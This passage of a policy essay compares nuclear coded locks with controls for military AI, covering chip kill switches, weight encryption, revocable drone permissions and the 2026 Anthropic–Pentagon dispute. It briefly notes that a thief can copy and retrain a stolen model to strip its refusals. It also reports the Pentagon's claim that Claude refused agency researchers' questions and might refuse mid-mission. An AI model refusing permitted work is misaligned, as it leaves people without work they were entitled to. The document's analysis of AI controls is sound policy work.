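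The story of the refusal comes from Agnew's recollection in an oral-history interview, so the officials' reasoning may have been fuller than he remembered. If he reported it correctly, the legal argument was weak, because China had tested a bomb in 1964 and so met the treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state, although it did not join the treaty until 1992. The Atomic Energy Act was a better reason to refuse, because it allowed the United States to share secret information about weapons only with allies that had approved agreements. A general explanation of the locks, like the one officials had given the public twenty years earlier, would probably have been lawful.

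Contacts between the laboratories continued. In 1988 Yu Min, often called the father of China's hydrogen bomb, visited Los Alamos with four colleagues from the Chinese weapons program. In 1990 five Americans toured Lop Nur and other weapons sites. Two were weapons scientists from Los Alamos, and three worked on intelligence about foreign weapons. Hecker believes that the Chinese knew about the intelligence work and let them in anyway.

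Early in 1994 a Chinese delegation visited Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, but the Energy Department turned down its request to see the Nevada test site in return for the tour of Lop Nur. Hecker went to China that March because, having watched the Soviet collapse, he wanted to know whether Chinese nuclear material was at similar risk. At a civilian institute in Beijing he found safety and security practices lax or missing. In June he gave the Energy Department a paper proposing further cooperation. He reports that by then the Chinese had made some overtures about the safety and security of nuclear weapons.

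Cooperation on civilian nuclear material was easier. From 1984 the Energy Department trained Chinese specialists in measuring and accounting for it, and by July 1994 five of them had completed long stays at the Los Alamos or Brookhaven laboratories. According to Hecker, these five laid the foundation of China's own system. He rejects the common American belief that China's weapons program succeeded mainly by stealing American secrets, and credits cooperation with helping make China a more responsible nuclear state. He took part in much of this work and is defending it, but his account of the training is specific and plausible.

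Even this kind of cooperation has since faltered. The two countries opened a joint nuclear security center near Beijing in 2016, but NTI (2026) reported that strategic competition had derailed official talks on nuclear security. NTI said it was holding unofficial meetings between experts at the center to keep the discussion going.

The Chinese case partly supports Ding's argument. The United States helped China with measuring nuclear material, which can be taught without discussing bombs, but not with locks. According to Agnew, however, officials refused the request for help with locks on legal grounds, before engineers on either side had tried to work out what they could safely exchange. Distrust of China may have made those officials readier to find a legal objection. Still, a transfer needs permission as well as engineers who can manage it, and the officials who disclosed the locks in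 1962 had not needed anyone else's agreement.

### Pakistan

After India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, American analysts began to discuss helping them make their arsenals safer. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapons and Ballistic Missile Proliferation in India and Pakistan* (2000) listed such help among four possible approaches, alongside more pressure, more incentives and no change. Interest grew after the attacks of September 11, 2001, because Pakistan had ties to the Taliban and faced violent extremists at home. Suggestions ranged from better guards and gates to coded locks.

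Press reports in October 2001 claimed that the United States was already helping Pakistan keep its weapons safe. More than three years later, the Congressional Research Service still described those reports as unconfirmed. Congress had allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $50 million of Nunn-Lugar money outside the former Soviet Union, but by January 2005 the only such spending was $20 million in Albania, on chemical weapons, so any help Pakistan had received by then was funded from another source.

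On November 18, 2007, the *New York Times* reported that the United States was secretly helping Pakistan to guard its nuclear arms. Pakistan's Foreign Office responded the next day, according to Dawn's *N-weapons security report distorted* (2007). It called the article a distorted and exaggerated picture of Pakistan's efforts to learn from other countries' best practices on nuclear safety and export controls, and said that its "red lines" had always been clear. The Foreign Office disputed the extent of the cooperation but did not deny that there was any, and it did not say what the red lines were. A country that feared someone might try to disable its weapons would have an obvious reason to refuse foreign locks on its warheads.

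That fear is also one reason the Russian program did not transfer easily to Pakistan. Gathering warheads in a few well-guarded places protects them from thieves but exposes them to attack, and rumors of an Indian or Israeli strike on Pakistan's nuclear sites have spread there during crises. Pakistan also had weaker conventional forces than India and was prepared to use nuclear weapons first, so it had strong incentives to move its nuclear weapons forward in a war.

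Whether a lock would help under those conditions depends on what Pakistan would do without one. If its army was going to send warheads to the front anyway, locked warheads would be much safer there than unlocked ones. If a lock persuaded its leaders to send them, the result could be worse than leaving them in storage. The United States had done both in Europe, deploying weapons before any locks existed and later deploying weapons because locks were planned.

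Other measures used in Russia were also a poor fit for Pakistan. The United States had paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian work so that they would not take their skills abroad, but Pakistan had no surplus of nuclear scientists. Its best-known scientist, A. Q. Khan, had sold nuclear technology, and reportedly a bomb design, to other countries, and locks on warheads would not have stopped him. The Congressional Research Service thought that personnel screening, including psychological profiling, was a more likely area for cooperation.

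Pakistan has described learning from best practices, which fits Ding's view that simple technologies are easier to share when trust is low. The support is weak, though, because the public evidence is mainly press reports and an official statement objecting to them.

### Ding and RAND on AI

Ding's study has drawn interest from people who write about artificial intelligence. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* explains that his findings bear on cooperation between rival countries on AI safety and on the feasibility of proposals for "Permissive Action Links for AI". If he is right, rivals could exchange simple safeguards fairly freely, but sharing a control that has to fit a particular AI system would require them to reveal more about their systems than they would normally want.

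RAND applies the history of the locks to China's AI. It suggests that the United States may want to make its competitors' AI safer for its own safety, as it did with Soviet weapons, and that contact between specialists now could make cooperation possible later. It also warns that help with safety must not advance China's AI capabilities, so it considers topics such as risk management and incident reporting safer than technical cooperation.

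The French case lends that warning some support, since safety advice and missile help came from the same people under the same arrangement. But the procedures and incident reports in RAND's remedy resemble the fences and training that the United States gave Russia and China, which were useful but did not put a control inside any weapon. The 1962 description did convey the idea of such a control, and was safe to share because knowing about a lock does not help anyone build a better bomb. An AI safeguard that also made the system more capable would be much harder to describe safely in public.

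## What does the history offer to people building controls into military AI?

Writers on AI take different things from nuclear history, and few of them start with the coded locks. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), a position paper, uses nuclear arms control as its main model, partly because both technologies pose existential risk and AI researchers already share intuitions about deterrence. It concedes that no historical analogy fits AI exactly. It leaves out telecommunications standards and chemical weapons treaties, which also hold lessons, because using several analogies would fragment its argument. The paper uses nuclear history mainly to convey how much is at stake.

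*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) likens AI to nuclear technology because failures of either can be catastrophic and irreversible. Its remedies include outside audits, incident reports, export controls and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that nuclear energy had explicit limits on acceptable risk, that governments have set none for AI, and that promoters of AI have filled the gap with talk of an arms race, which lowers the standard. The closest equivalent for nuclear weapons is Walske's limit of one in a million. Some American weapons still did not meet it 22 years later, so a numerical limit alone is not enough.

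Proposals for "Permissive Action Links for AI" imply that engineers can build a control into an AI system that prevents its use until the right authority releases it. How well that works depends on how closely the AI system resembles a warhead. Ding's study of technology sharing is relevant to these proposals.

### A file instead of a warhead

Every American warhead was an object in one place. The Atomic Energy Commission made it, a custodian could count it, and technicians could reach it to add a lock. An AI model's abilities are in its weights, a large file of numbers that training produces. Anyone with access to the file can copy it, and the owner may not notice, because the original is still there.

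Some protections that work well on a warhead are weaker on an AI model because the model can be copied. A Category D lock disables the weapon after too many wrong codes, so a thief gets only a few tries. Someone who steals a model's file can keep a spare copy and start again after a lockout. The thief can also retrain the model to comply with requests its makers wanted it to refuse.

The nearest equivalent to a coded lock is to encrypt the model's weights and keep the key somewhere else. This would protect a stolen file well, but the computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and anyone who copies them while they are decrypted has a permanently unlocked version. Headquarters could change the code on a bomb after a leak, but changing the encryption key would not lock a copy that was already decrypted.

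Some developers also publish their models' weights for anyone to use. *Three Lenses* points out that nuclear fission requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, while models spread cheaply after release. The Belfer Center (2025) at Harvard adds that training an advanced model is too expensive for smaller states, but that foundation models, general-purpose models that others can adapt, have made military AI much easier for them to obtain. American locks did not restrain Soviet warheads either, but foreign armies can download published models and remove their controls, and they had no such access to American warheads.

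### A lock on the chip

Some researchers have therefore proposed putting the control in the specialized chips that train and run advanced models. Chips resemble warheads more than model weights do, because they are physical, expensive and hard to make. One proposal is a license that expires, after which the chip would not run at full speed until its owner got a new code from the issuer. Another would make it possible to verify roughly where a chip is, to help detect smuggling. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require such a location check on export-controlled chips. Nvidia, the leading maker, has objected to built-in kill switches, arguing that hackers and hostile governments would find and exploit them.

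A lock on a chip can stop a model from running on that chip, but someone can move the model to a chip without a lock, just as someone can remove a warhead from a locked missile silo. Chips already sold are a further problem. Sandia could send conversion kits to Europe because the United States still owned the warheads there, but a chipmaker doesn't have that control over its customers' machines.

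The supplier's power over the lock is a harder problem. Britain keeps its submarine missiles free of any American code, and a foreign buyer of American chips would not want an American license in them for the same reason. The US government has the same concern about its own suppliers. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, orders agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or secretly alter an AI system on which American forces depend. A chip that needed its maker's permission to run would break that rule, so military chips would have to be exempt from licensing, or the government would have to issue the licenses itself. Chip locks therefore look more promising for limiting exports than for controlling American forces.

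### Permission that has to last

A permissive action link enforces a single yes-or-no decision before anyone uses the weapon. An AI system on a drone may choose a route, classify objects and pick targets for hours, so even a commander who was right to release it may want to stop it twenty minutes later.

An article for the Modern War Institute at West Point describes a gap between the authority a commander holds and what an autonomous system does "in the seconds before anyone can intervene." Another article for the institute argues that the Pentagon should test permission as something that changes over time. Commanders need separate rules for withdrawing and restoring a system's authority to act. Suppose a drone may attack on its own only while its estimated accuracy is above 95 percent. If the estimate wavers between 94 and 96, the permission will switch on and off repeatedly. Withdrawing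 permission at 95 percent and restoring it only at 98 avoids this. Thermostats use the same method to avoid rapid switching.

The nuclear record offers little guidance on controlling military AI after its first authorized use, because nuclear controls, such as the key in a submarine's safe, are strongest before that point.

Wiesner's argument that a combination can be sent with the order to fire doesn't apply to a weapon that has to work without communications. Armies want autonomous drones partly because an enemy can jam the link to a human pilot. A drone that had to wait for a code before each attack would be useless once the link was jammed. A commander could still enter a code at launch, along with limits on the area and duration of the mission. After that, control depends on how well the drone keeps to those limits.

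### How often it may fail

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) contrasts nuclear weapons, which rested on rigorous physics, with AI research, which often advances by "atheoretical tinkering." The contrast is slightly overstated, since weapons designers struggled for a long time to establish one-point safety.

A clearer difference is the number of chances to fail. Even thirty accidents at Walske's limit would carry a combined risk of only about three in 100,000. If a targeting system misidentifies a target once in a million decisions, and an army's drones make a million decisions in a campaign, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63 percent. An army might accept that risk, because a misidentified truck is a far smaller disaster than a nuclear explosion. But a standard for AI has to specify whether it applies to each decision, each mission or each war. Walske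 had to sort out the same ambiguity in 1968.

AI is easier to test than a warhead in one way. Nobody could carry out three million trials of a warhead, but a laboratory can run a program three million times in simulation. But the simulation has to resemble the battle, and an enemy will look for conditions it left out. Copies of a model also share its faults, so if two copies check each other's targets, a scene that fools one will probably fool both, just as two strong links made from the same bad batch of metal could both fail.

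The barrier and strong link that Stevens's group developed for fires and crashes may transfer better than the coded lock, because they do not depend on predicting every failure. Designers of an armed drone could likewise keep the firing circuit separate from the AI and make it respond only to a signal from a human operator's device, without needing to know everything the AI might do. This gives no protection when the AI itself has to supply the signal, or when a commander fires the weapon on bad advice from an AI system.

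### What the rules require

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." An official called the 2023 update "a clarification, not a major change," according to an account on the Pentagon's DoD ManTech site. The update clarified which weapons need an additional review by senior officials before formal development and again before fielding.

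In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense, a trade news site, that no weapon had yet been required to go through that review. Either no program had the combination of autonomy and lethality that triggers the review, or some had received waivers, which the deputy secretary of defense can grant for "urgent military need."

Other governments use similar words with different emphases, according to The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional debate.

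| Who | Standard |
|---|---|
| United States, Directive 3000.09 | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | "Appropriate human oversight" |
| NATO, principles revised in 2024 | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care," with clear human responsibility |
| 42 states in a joint statement, September 2025 | "Meaningful human control" |

None of these phrases specifies what a weapon must be physically unable to do without a person. They resemble "custody" in the 1950s, a word that everyone accepted even as it came to mean less on the runway. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, finds no agreement even on what "autonomous weapons" means. The builders of coded locks did not have this problem, because everyone could agree on whether a bomb was armed.

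Trump's June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive. As of early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published an update. The memorandum calls for AI that is reliable, "steerable" and "controllable," and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists these aims alongside faster AI adoption. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a fierce argument in Washington over whether existing guardrails are adequate. A Senate panel has approved its own rules, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, though a committee vote does not make them law.

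Governments have been more definite about nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and China's President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use them. The month before, Biden's guidance had barred American agencies from using AI to take the human out of the President's nuclear decisions. The public text of Trump's memorandum, which rescinded Biden's National Security Memorandum-25 and its associated guidance, does not mention nuclear weapons. The memorandum stresses the constitutional chain of command and promised a classified annex that may cover nuclear weapons, so the omission is not evidence that the administration wants software to make the decision. But the omission weakens the public commitment. An August 2026 opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn't know that yet*, makes this complaint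 in its title.

A rule that a human must control the launch decision can also leave out AI systems that advise that human. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), whose contributors include Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College, notes this gap in a requirement to keep a human in the loop and calls for a ban on AI in nuclear launch decisions. A coded lock does not help if an AI system mistakes a flock of birds for incoming missiles and the President believes the warning.

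### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Kennedy wanted the locks, and they strengthened his control over his own forces and his allies. In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, tried to keep limits on military use, although the government did not want them.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes the appeals court's account of the dispute. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans." In January Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense), told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave him until February 27 to accept the language. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth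 determined that Claude was a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The Pentagon's case was about reliability in combat. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, reports that the government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had claimed a possible operation would violate its terms. Officials feared that people would die if the model refused to cooperate during a mission. *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), published by Freedom Bunker, quotes a broader complaint that Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, made on CNBC on November 20. He said that the company barred battlefield management and weapons development,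 and that weapons developers are the ones who supply his department. The restrictions described in the court's opinion are narrower than the ones Michael described.

Anthropic argued that Congress had written the law against hostile actors and that nobody had shown that the company was hostile. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) describes the company's petition to the appeals court, in which it objects that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress had required. Anthropic also maintains that the government was punishing it for its public statements on AI safety. The company estimates its losses in the billions of dollars, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul that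 draws on Reuters and Al Jazeera.

Hegseth had used two statutes, and the courts split on them. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation he had made under a law on sabotage by an "adversary," finding it to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). Her order left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude but, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), prohibited a wider campaign against the company for refusing the contract terms.

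On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, finding that the department had "ample support" (Stanciuc 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority held that the statute, which covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person," did not require bad intent. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought it required malicious intent. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the judges thought the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model afterwards. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its version of Claude after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority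 also accepted that the department had not followed the required procedure but called the error harmless.

Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion remains in effect until the court agrees to rehear the case.

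The Pentagon's worry resembles Lemnitzer's fear that a lock could disarm American troops, but the services eventually accepted locks because their own commanders held the codes. No general could lift Anthropic's limits by entering a code, so they are closer to the host-country code that Wohlstetter suggested. It is hard to imagine Kennedy accepting a veto from a manufacturer.

Anthropic's bargaining position was also much weaker than the Atomic Energy Commission's. The Pentagon could not buy warheads elsewhere in 1962, but in 2026 it could look for other AI suppliers, and Trump's memorandum directs agencies to use several so that they do not depend on one. A company's limits can keep its own product out of uses it objects to, but they cannot prevent those uses if a competitor is willing to supply a product for them.

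None of this shows that the limits were wrong. Coded locks prevent unauthorized use, but Anthropic was worried about what an authorized user might do, and the history of the locks offers no solution to that. The Atomic Energy Act's limits on sharing weapons with allies are a better precedent, because they applied to the President himself. The Council on Foreign Relations has published a similar argument that Congress should set the limits on AI and write the revised rules on weapon autonomy into law. A legal limit would apply to every supplier, so the Pentagon could not escape it by changing vendors.

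### Does safety make deployment easier?

The most serious objection to using nuclear locks as a precedent is that they helped put more weapons in the field, first by ending Kennedy's halt on shipments and later by making it easier to move weapons out of storage in a crisis. Someone who opposes military AI could conclude that good controls would only speed its deployment.

The Pentagon openly uses its "responsible AI" work to help speed up adoption, according to the Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), and Trump's memorandum makes assurance one of four pillars of a policy of faster adoption. In September Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, under a four-star officer, to build and supply drones and robots across the services. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*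 reports that security experts in both the United States and China have meanwhile called for guardrails on military AI, including where it involves nuclear weapons. According to an internal memorandum obtained by Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, the command is due to reach its first working stage by October 1, 2027, and the secretary can delegate authorities he already has if Congress does not pass the legislation the planners want.

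The controls are running behind. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported on October 14 that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts as of February, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in its plan were unfinished in April. A council to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The auditors also surveyed officials on ten AI projects, out of more than 300. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the answers:

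- Six of the ten had identified risks in using their systems in the field, which may be a good sign, since a team that finds no risks may not have looked.
- Four reported that their project's requirements did not match the department's own principles for responsible AI.
- Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment.

Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the principles come from a memo rather than a binding instruction. The survey also relied on what officials chose to report. The Joint Committee learned more in 1960 by visiting the bases and looking at the bombs.

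The objection is weaker if an army has already decided to field the weapons. Locks made the bombs on German runways safer, and a separate firing circuit makes a drone safer. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered the same as "operationally effective AI," because the tests that reveal a system's limits also teach troops when to trust it. Sandia's engineers would have recognized the argument, and it is a good one when the weapons will be fielded regardless.

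Controls matter more when somebody can refuse to deploy a system without them. Kennedy's halt on weapons shipments gave him that power, though he let the shipments resume before the locks were in place. Nobody has imposed a similar halt on military AI, so the people who build its controls have less leverage than Wiesner had.
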